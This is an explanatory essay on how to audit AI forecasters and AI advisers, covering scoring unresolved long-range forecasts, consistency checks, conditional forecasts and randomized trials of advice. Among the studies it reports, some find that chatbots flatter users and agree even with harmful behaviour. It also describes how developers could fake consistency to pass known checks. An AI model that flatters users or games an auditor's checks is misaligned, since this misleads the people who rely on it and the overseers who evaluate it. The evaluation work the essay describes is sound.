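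Suppose an auditor asks two forecasters at the start of 2026 how likely each of 1,000 unrelated events is to happen before 2040. Each event has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, so its chance of happening before 2040 is about 25 percent. An honest forecaster gives that probability for every event, while a careless one says 90 percent every time. After three years, about 59 of the events have happened. The table gives the two forecasters' Brier scores.

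| What the auditor scores | Honest forecaster | Careless forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 59 resolved questions, after three years | 0.563 | 0.010 |
| All 1,000 questions, using the chance of the event happening within three years | 0.055 | 0.165 |
| All 1,000 questions, in 2040 | 0.186 | 0.613 |

A few questions that resolve before their deadlines can distort a real track record. Lehmann collected forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent at the same forecast probability. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

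The bias can also reverse a conclusion. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when AI developments would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, which suggests that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. But forecasters had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25 percent chance of resolving by then. Even at the lowest probabilities consistent with the published ranges, about six of those 11 should have resolved, and only four had. If anything, forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was, although the sample is small.

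The simplest remedy is to group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline passes, even if some of its questions resolve earlier. For the 2040 questions, the auditor would have to wait fourteen years.

To get results sooner, the auditor can ask each system at the start for the chance that the event happens in each year. After three years, every question then has a forecast to score, whether or not the event has happened. If a system gave only a total probability *p* for *T* years, the auditor can assume that the risk is the same every year:

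Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

A forecast of 25 percent over fourteen years converts to about 2 percent a year, or 6 percent over three years. The careless forecaster's 90 percent converts to 39 percent over three years. The middle row of the table uses these figures.

A constant risk is a reasonable assumption for earthquakes but not for colds halving, because the project that prompted the question doesn't expect to sell a product for at least five to seven years. The chance of colds halving by 2029 is therefore close to zero. Systems should supply the yearly probabilities themselves for this reason.

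The logarithmic score suits this method because the yearly scores add up to the score for the whole forecast. If the event never happens, a 25 percent forecast scores 0.288, which is the sum of fourteen yearly scores of about 0.0205.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead and found that we can learn very little from past examples. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was seldom a baseline for judging how hard the questions were. The researchers behind even the best-known studies apparently never went back to check the results.

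Precise forecasts can also become impossible to check. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over. The question about colds may have the same problem because, as noted in the output of FutureSearch's system, the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population. An auditor should name a source for each long-range question, a replacement in case that source stops publishing, and a person to decide the outcome if both fail.

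The best evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also forecast border changes and secessions. The table gives Brier scores for the forecasters and for a baseline that always forecasts the rate at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

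| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: experts | Others | Baseline | Borders: experts | Others | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but the 25-year forecasts still beat the baseline. Subject knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Experts did so 97 percent of the time for nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while the figure for borders five years ahead was only 86 percent, so the subject of a forecast can matter more than its horizon.

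This evidence has serious limits. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that seldom change, and acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The experts gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent, so one nuclear war would have made the experts look worse.

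Most other public records are shorter. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found few scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. More questions resolve in 2030.

Language models that forecast well are too new to have a ten-year live record. Zhang and Stadie found that models forecast less accurately as their knowledge ages, but this is only indirect evidence about longer-range forecasts. In November 2026, Alexander said researchers still needed to find out how quickly AI forecasters lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

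### Nearer milestones

While a long-range question is open, the auditor can ask the system about events that would have to happen first. For a question about colds, these include a large trial of a preventive nasal spray, its approval by regulators, and its widespread use. If the system forecasts that regulators will approve a spray by 2033, the auditor can score that forecast seven years before the main question resolves.

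Milestones can also reveal disagreements behind identical forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18 percent chance of having nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of getting the weapons. The other reverses the two numbers. The regime's survival would be strong evidence against the first person's reasoning.

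But a system can be good at forecasting trials and approvals and still misjudge whether people will use the spray. A lead at short range can even reverse at longer range, as it did when higher-ranked models forecast measles outbreaks. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100, so short-range accuracy doesn't help anyone choose between the optimists and the pessimists. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters who were more accurate at short range will also be more accurate at long range. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament will let researchers compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

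### Contradictions between forecasts

An auditor can check today whether a system's forecasts contradict one another. For example, a system might give a 30 percent chance that a spray for colds will be approved by 2033, and a 20 percent chance that the number of colds will halve if the spray is approved. It should then give a 6 percent chance that both will happen. If it gives 15 percent instead, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

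*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into automatic tests. It measures each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A system that gives an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite a 60 percent chance is right at the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this test of opposites on 58 percent of the questions from forecasting websites.

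They then compared the contradictions with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. For the rule in the spray example, systems with larger contradictions had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, so the contradictions reflected more than general ability. The test of opposites was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

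Those questions resolved within a few months, so the results don't show that consistency predicts accuracy over years. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will provide some evidence of whether it does.

Consistency is also easy to fake. A system that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks. When the researchers automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, it became more consistent on the rules they had targeted but not reliably more accurate. Developers who know which rules the auditor uses can make the same adjustments. The auditor should therefore treat contradictions as a reason for doubt but not treat their absence as evidence of skill.

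Forecasts of the same event made at different times can also be checked against each other. Early forecasts use less information, so they should usually be less extreme than later ones. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2012) turns this into statistical tests. As the event approaches, the average squared error should fall and the average squared forecast should rise, and the second of these can be tested without knowing the outcomes.

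Suppose a system initially gives half of a large set of events a 10 percent chance and the other half a 90 percent chance. The average squared forecast is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41. Three years later, it gives the first group a 30 percent chance and the second a 70 percent chance, and the average falls to 0.29. Either the early forecasts were too extreme or the later ones left out information that had been available to the system.

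Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the Federal Reserve's internal economic forecasts. Croushore (2012), in *Comment*, objected that they hadn't checked whether the results depended on the years they chose. An auditor of AI systems would also have to find out whether a revision came from news or from a new version of the system. A system that forecasts the usual frequency of similar events and never revises would pass the test of squared forecasts but would be of little use to a buyer.

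### Panels and simulated worlds

Another method scores forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each forecaster expects the others to try to be accurate, its best guess of their answers is its own most accurate forecast.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to different scoring methods. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for questions that are hard to score in the usual way, such as those about long-range scenarios.

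Two AI systems built on the same model could do well on this test by predicting each other almost perfectly, even if they shared every mistake. The auditor should instead use a panel of human experts and keep its answers secret until the systems have submitted theirs.

Even then, the method penalizes a system that has better evidence than the panel. If the panel puts the chance that colds will halve at 7 percent and a system has good evidence for 30 percent, the system will score best by answering 7. The auditor should therefore ask for the system's own forecast and, separately, its prediction of the panel's answer. A system that predicts the panel's answer correctly but gives a different forecast can at least identify the usual view, though only the outcomes can show whether it was right to depart from it.

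Long-range forecasts could be checked quickly in a simulated world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can replay the same position many times and see how often each outcome occurs. An auditor could use the same method to test forecasts of events hundreds of turns ahead, but skill at predicting a game may not carry over to medicine or politics.

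### What to report after one, three and ten years

After one year, the auditor has no long-range results and should say so at the top of the report. The report should list every open forecast with its date, version, deadline, source and yearly probabilities, and show how many questions will reach their deadlines each year. The heading for scores on short questions should state their longest horizon. The results of consistency checks and panel predictions should go in a separate table, and the auditor should not combine them with accuracy into one number.

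After three years, the auditor can score the yearly probabilities for every question, including those still open, and compare them with a baseline. The first milestones will also have resolved. These results support claims only about forecasts up to three years ahead, so a maker should not advertise them as proof that its 2040 forecasts are good. The auditor can also test whether forecasts became more extreme as their deadlines approached.

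After ten years, the auditor can score the first complete set of ten-year forecasts. With 200 independent questions, the standard error of a system's average lead over the baseline would be about 0.018 Brier points, if the lead on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.25. The real uncertainty will be larger because faster AI progress, a war or a pandemic could affect many outcomes together. The auditor should therefore show how the result changes when each group of related questions is left out in turn.

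The ten-year results will also show which substitutes worked. For an audit that began in 2026, those results will come in 2036, four years before the question about colds resolves. If the systems with the fewest contradictions in year one have the best ten-year scores, later audits can give that check more weight. Auditors can stop relying on the milestones if results on them did not predict those scores.

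## Scoring advice instead of forecasts

Suppose an AI adviser tells a café owner to raise her prices, and her profit then falls by $200 a month. The advice may still have been good. If a rival had just opened across the street, her profit might have fallen by $400 a month at the old prices. Nobody can observe the same café in the same months without the price rise. This is the counterfactual problem, and it makes advice much harder to score than a forecast.

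Reports of losses from AI advice often lack this comparison. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (PBS News, *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt*, 2026). That percentage doesn't show how many people gained, or what those who lost money would have lost by following their own judgment.

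Advice is also often vague, and it varies with each user's circumstances and wording. Many users follow only part of it. The café owner may raise the price of coffee but not the price of cakes.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Advice can change the outcome that an auditor would use to score it. Suppose a system warns a regulator that a bank has a 60 percent chance of failing within a year. The regulator makes the bank raise more capital, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, and the bank survives. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.36. A system that had underestimated the risk at 5 percent would get a better score of 0.0025, although the regulator would have done nothing if it had relied on that forecast.

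If the regulator acts on any forecast of 50 percent or more, no single forecast can be right. Publishing 60 percent lowers the true chance to 10 percent, while publishing 10 percent leaves it at 60. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this kind of problem the prophet's dilemma and recommends a conditional forecast. The system forecasts 60 percent if the regulator does nothing and 10 percent if the bank raises capital, and both numbers can be right whatever the regulator decides. Climate scientists already do this by forecasting temperatures for several levels of air pollution.

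### Following the advice on paper

An auditor can score advice by calculating what a client who followed it exactly would have earned, as Hulbert Ratings does even for vague newsletters. The auditor needs the dated advice, a hypothetical client whose circumstances stay the same, and fixed, written rules for turning the advice into trades. The auditor can then compare the client's return with that of an index fund, a low-cost fund that holds the whole market.

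This works for shares because the market publishes prices for those the adviser rejected as well as those it recommended. It doesn't work for the café because nobody can observe the profit the owner would have made at her old prices.

The scoring rules can determine how much credit the adviser gets. Suppose the adviser tells a client with $20,000 in technology shares to "trim" them, and the shares then fall 30 percent. The advice saved the client $1,500 if "trim" means selling a quarter of the shares, or $3,000 if it means selling half. The auditor should publish results under two or three reasonable readings. If the adviser beats the index fund under only some of them, the advice was too vague to score.

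If an adviser tailors its answers, the auditor can invent twenty clients with different ages, incomes and debts, and ask for advice for each of them every month. The results still assume that clients follow the advice exactly. They can also make a popular adviser look more skilled than it is, because its customers may push up the price of a small company's shares by buying them.

### Scoring the forecasts inside the advice

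A recommendation that a café raise prices by 5 percent depends on a forecast, perhaps that the café will lose fewer than 3 percent of its customers. The auditor can ask the adviser for such forecasts and score them like any others. Some will be conditional, like Mantic's forecasts of company results under different scenarios. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that makes forecasts with and without a condition together so that they are consistent with each other, though both can still be wrong.

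A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If 300 of 1,000 café owners raise their prices, the auditor gets 300 scores for forecasts about raising prices and 700 for forecasts about keeping them. The adviser also influences which condition comes true. If it tells owners that keeping their old prices will ruin them, few will keep them, and the claim will rarely be tested. The auditor can ask undecided volunteers to let a random draw choose for them. If the draw gives the unpopular option a one in ten chance, each case where that option is drawn should count ten times.

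Alexander writes that the AI systems that did badly on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions and expected it to improve gradually. They were working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

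Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins because the economy is already bad. If the economy stays bad, a forecaster who predicted a bad economy if that party won was right, but a voter still doesn't know whether the party did any harm.

The same thing can happen to the café owner. Suppose cafés that raise their prices go on to earn $300 a month more than those that don't, but $250 of the difference exists because busy cafés raise prices more often. A forecast of $300 is accurate as a description of such cafés, but the owner can expect only $50 from raising hers. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) proves that this error affects even a perfect predictor if it learned only from what people happened to do:

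Predicted difference = effect of the action + bias

Here the bias is $250, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

A causal forecast estimates only the effect of the action. Alexander explains that a system could build one from many conditional forecasts by changing the action and holding other relevant facts fixed. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method will fail if the system leaves out a fact that influenced both the action and the outcome.

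To test causal forecasts, an auditor needs a world it can run twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the strategy game Freeciv. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, including each civilization's cities, treasury and technologies, and forecasts what will happen between turns 90 and 270. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on, and score the forecasts against the changed game.

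Lee and colleagues have tried two changes so far, making a civilization a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed game better, on average, when told about the change, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested separately, and its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it was told about the republic. With a meaningless condition, it scored 0.165. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responds to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts moved in the wrong direction, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored better.

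Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, and have not yet scored forecasts against many replays of the same game. The computer players follow fixed rules, unlike a café's competitors. Models' ranks on ordinary questions about the game correlated at only 0.43 with their ranks on ForecastBench's dataset questions. An auditor could use the game to find systems that handle cause and effect badly, but a good result would not show that a system gives good business advice.

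### Sending testers with scripted cases

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained testers, posing as customers, to human financial advisers. The testers made more than 250 visits in the Boston area, according to Schoar (2015). Some said they wanted to buy whatever had recently risen, or that they held their savings in their employer's shares. Others said they already had a sensible portfolio of cheap index funds. The advisers generally failed to correct the mistakes, and made them worse when that helped to sell expensive products. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, in 50 percent.

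An auditor using this method writes the cases, decides in advance what good advice would be, and measures how often the adviser gives it. With an AI system, the auditor can have the result within a day. The auditor can also change one detail at a time to see whether the advice changes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 30 medical cases, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with examination and laboratory findings added. The researchers based the right answers on published medical guidelines. They varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care to see whether these changed how urgently the chatbot told the patient to seek help.

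Several recent tests found faults in chatbots' advice. The British consumer organization Which? asked each of six AI tools 40 common questions on subjects such as money, law and health, and found some of the advice inaccurate or risky. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports a University of Georgia study in which chatbots' financial advice was inconsistent. MIT Sloan describes research in which chatbots relied on simple rules of thumb and advised people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings. The advice improved when the researchers wrote long, precise questions, which ordinary customers seldom do. Testers should therefore write as customers do, and use accounts that don't identify them as testers.

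Experts often disagree about what good advice is. In *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted advice as bad only if it would suit no investor. A recommendation to buy only individual risky shares is bad by this standard, because a diversified portfolio is better for both cautious and bold clients. The standard avoids most disagreements, but it doesn't identify mediocre advice.

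Scripted cases can also hide problems that arise when a real person has to describe the situation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten medical cases each, and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they normally would at home. Given the full cases directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, significantly less often than people without them. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

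Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the person's first message left out important information. Two people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot correctly sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. When the researchers replaced the people with AI programs acting as patients, the results were better and only weakly related to those of real users. The chatbots dated from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but an auditor has to test them with real people to find out.

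### Giving access at random

An auditor can measure what advice does to people's lives by offering the adviser to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers. If *Y*₁ is a person's outcome with the adviser and *Y*₀ is the same person's outcome without it, then

Value of the advice = average of *Y*₁ − average of *Y*₀

An auditor can't observe the same person's outcome both with and without the adviser. But randomly choosing which half of the people get the adviser makes the two halves alike on average, so the auditor can estimate the adviser's average effect by subtracting the average outcome of the half without it from that of the half with it.

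Otis and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind with 640 small business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. Half received a business assistant built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. Four fifths of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that the assistant had no clear average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The assistant used GPT-4, which is long out of date, so these numbers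 are a poor guide to today's advisers.

An average can hide such harm. In a hypothetical trial, half of 2,000 owners get the adviser. In each half, 700 owners have strong businesses and 300 have weak ones, and monthly profits have a standard deviation of $200.

| Owners | Effect if everyone follows the advice | Effect if half follow it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong businesses | +$60 | +$30 | $11 |
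| Weak businesses | −$40 | −$20 | $16 |
| All | +$30 | +$15 | $9 |

If everyone follows the advice, the average owner gains $30 a month, and the maker can truthfully advertise that even though three in ten owners lose $40. The harm is about two and a half standard errors, so the auditor would probably notice it, but only after looking at the weak businesses separately. The auditor should name such groups before the trial begins.

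If only half the owners follow the advice, all the measured effects shrink by half:

Measured effect = share who follow the advice × effect on those who follow it

This assumes that the offer does nothing for people who ignore it. The harm to weak businesses is now only 1.2 standard errors from zero and looks like chance. The auditor would need four times as many owners to detect it as reliably as before. Comparing owners who followed the advice with those who ignored it would not help, because owners with spare time and money may find advice easier to follow and would have done better anyway.

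*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent trial, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, although the researchers had not told the chatbot to advise them. The personal advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the talk about hobbies. The results are self-reported and follow a single conversation, and an audit of a product that customers use for years would need a much longer trial.

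Control groups can rarely avoid AI now, so Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave theirs standard AI tools in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*. Students in summer entrepreneurship programs who also practiced with simulated AI colleagues wrote business plans that scored significantly higher. The trial measured what this practice adds to the AI tools students already have, which is what a buyer needs to know. But a good plan is only a first step toward a profitable business, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

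When an auditor can't assign people to an adviser at random, they can compare people who start using it at different times. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, did this with customers of an American wealth management platform, matching the questions they asked an AI assistant with their trades. After they started using the assistant, investors put more into index funds relative to individual shares. The expected return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

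Here the people who started out worst gained most, the opposite of the result in Kenya, so an auditor can't assume that AI advice always favors people who were already doing well. The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would give, because an investor who has just decided to diversify may start using the assistant for that reason, and would have bought index funds without it.

The maker will probably release several versions during a long trial, so the auditor can enroll a new group of volunteers each year and report each group's results along with the versions its members used.

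### What to measure over several years

People may be pleased with advice for a month and regret it three years later. To measure regret, the auditor should ask clients at the time of a decision what they would do without the adviser, then compare the outcome with that plan. Suppose a client planned to leave $10,000 in a savings account at 3 percent but followed advice to buy an index fund, which lost 8 percent in the first year. The client is $1,100 worse off than under the original plan. A first-year loss is weak evidence about advice meant for a twenty-year investment, so the auditor should repeat the comparison later.

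Nobody can calculate how a different choice of career would have turned out. The auditor can instead ask people after one, three and five years whether they would make the same decision again. Unlucky people may regret following even good advice, so the share of people with regrets is useful mainly in a randomized trial, where bad luck should be equally common in both groups.

Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of advice because people like to hear that they are right. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that chatbots tend to agree with people who ask for personal advice, even when those people describe harmful or illegal behavior. An auditor can test for flattery by sending each case twice, once from a client who wants to sell a business and once from a client who wants to keep it. Suppose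 the adviser sides with the client both times in 40 of 100 cases. If its recommendation also changes in 10 of 100 cases when the auditor repeats the same message, flattery probably explains about 30 of the 40.

Conflicts of interest can appear long after an audit begins, because the adviser's maker can start taking commissions or selling advertising at any time. The auditor should send the same scripted cases every few months and count how often the adviser recommends products that earn its maker money. If a fund's share of the recommendations jumps from 20 to 60 percent just after its manager signs a deal with the maker, the auditor should ask why. Disclosing the conflict may not be enough, since Schoar reports that a German rule requiring financial advisers to explain how they earn their money had no noticeable effect. In the Boston visits, advisers with a legal duty to act in the client's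 interest gave better and less biased advice than ordinary brokers.

Rare bad advice can do great harm without showing up in an average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 clients gain $100 each by following an adviser and the other one loses $50,000. The average gain is still about $50. A trial with 500 clients has a 61 percent chance of including nobody who loses money, and its results would then show an average gain of $100 and no harm.

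Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to block dangerous advice before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people, or about 1 percent, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. If someone had one unfiltered conversation a month, with the same risk each time, the chance of seeing at least one such message within five years would be about 44 percent.

The auditor should investigate every report of serious harm and publish how many conversations it checked. If it finds no harmful advice in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. For a product with a million conversations a year, that would mean 3,000 harmful ones.
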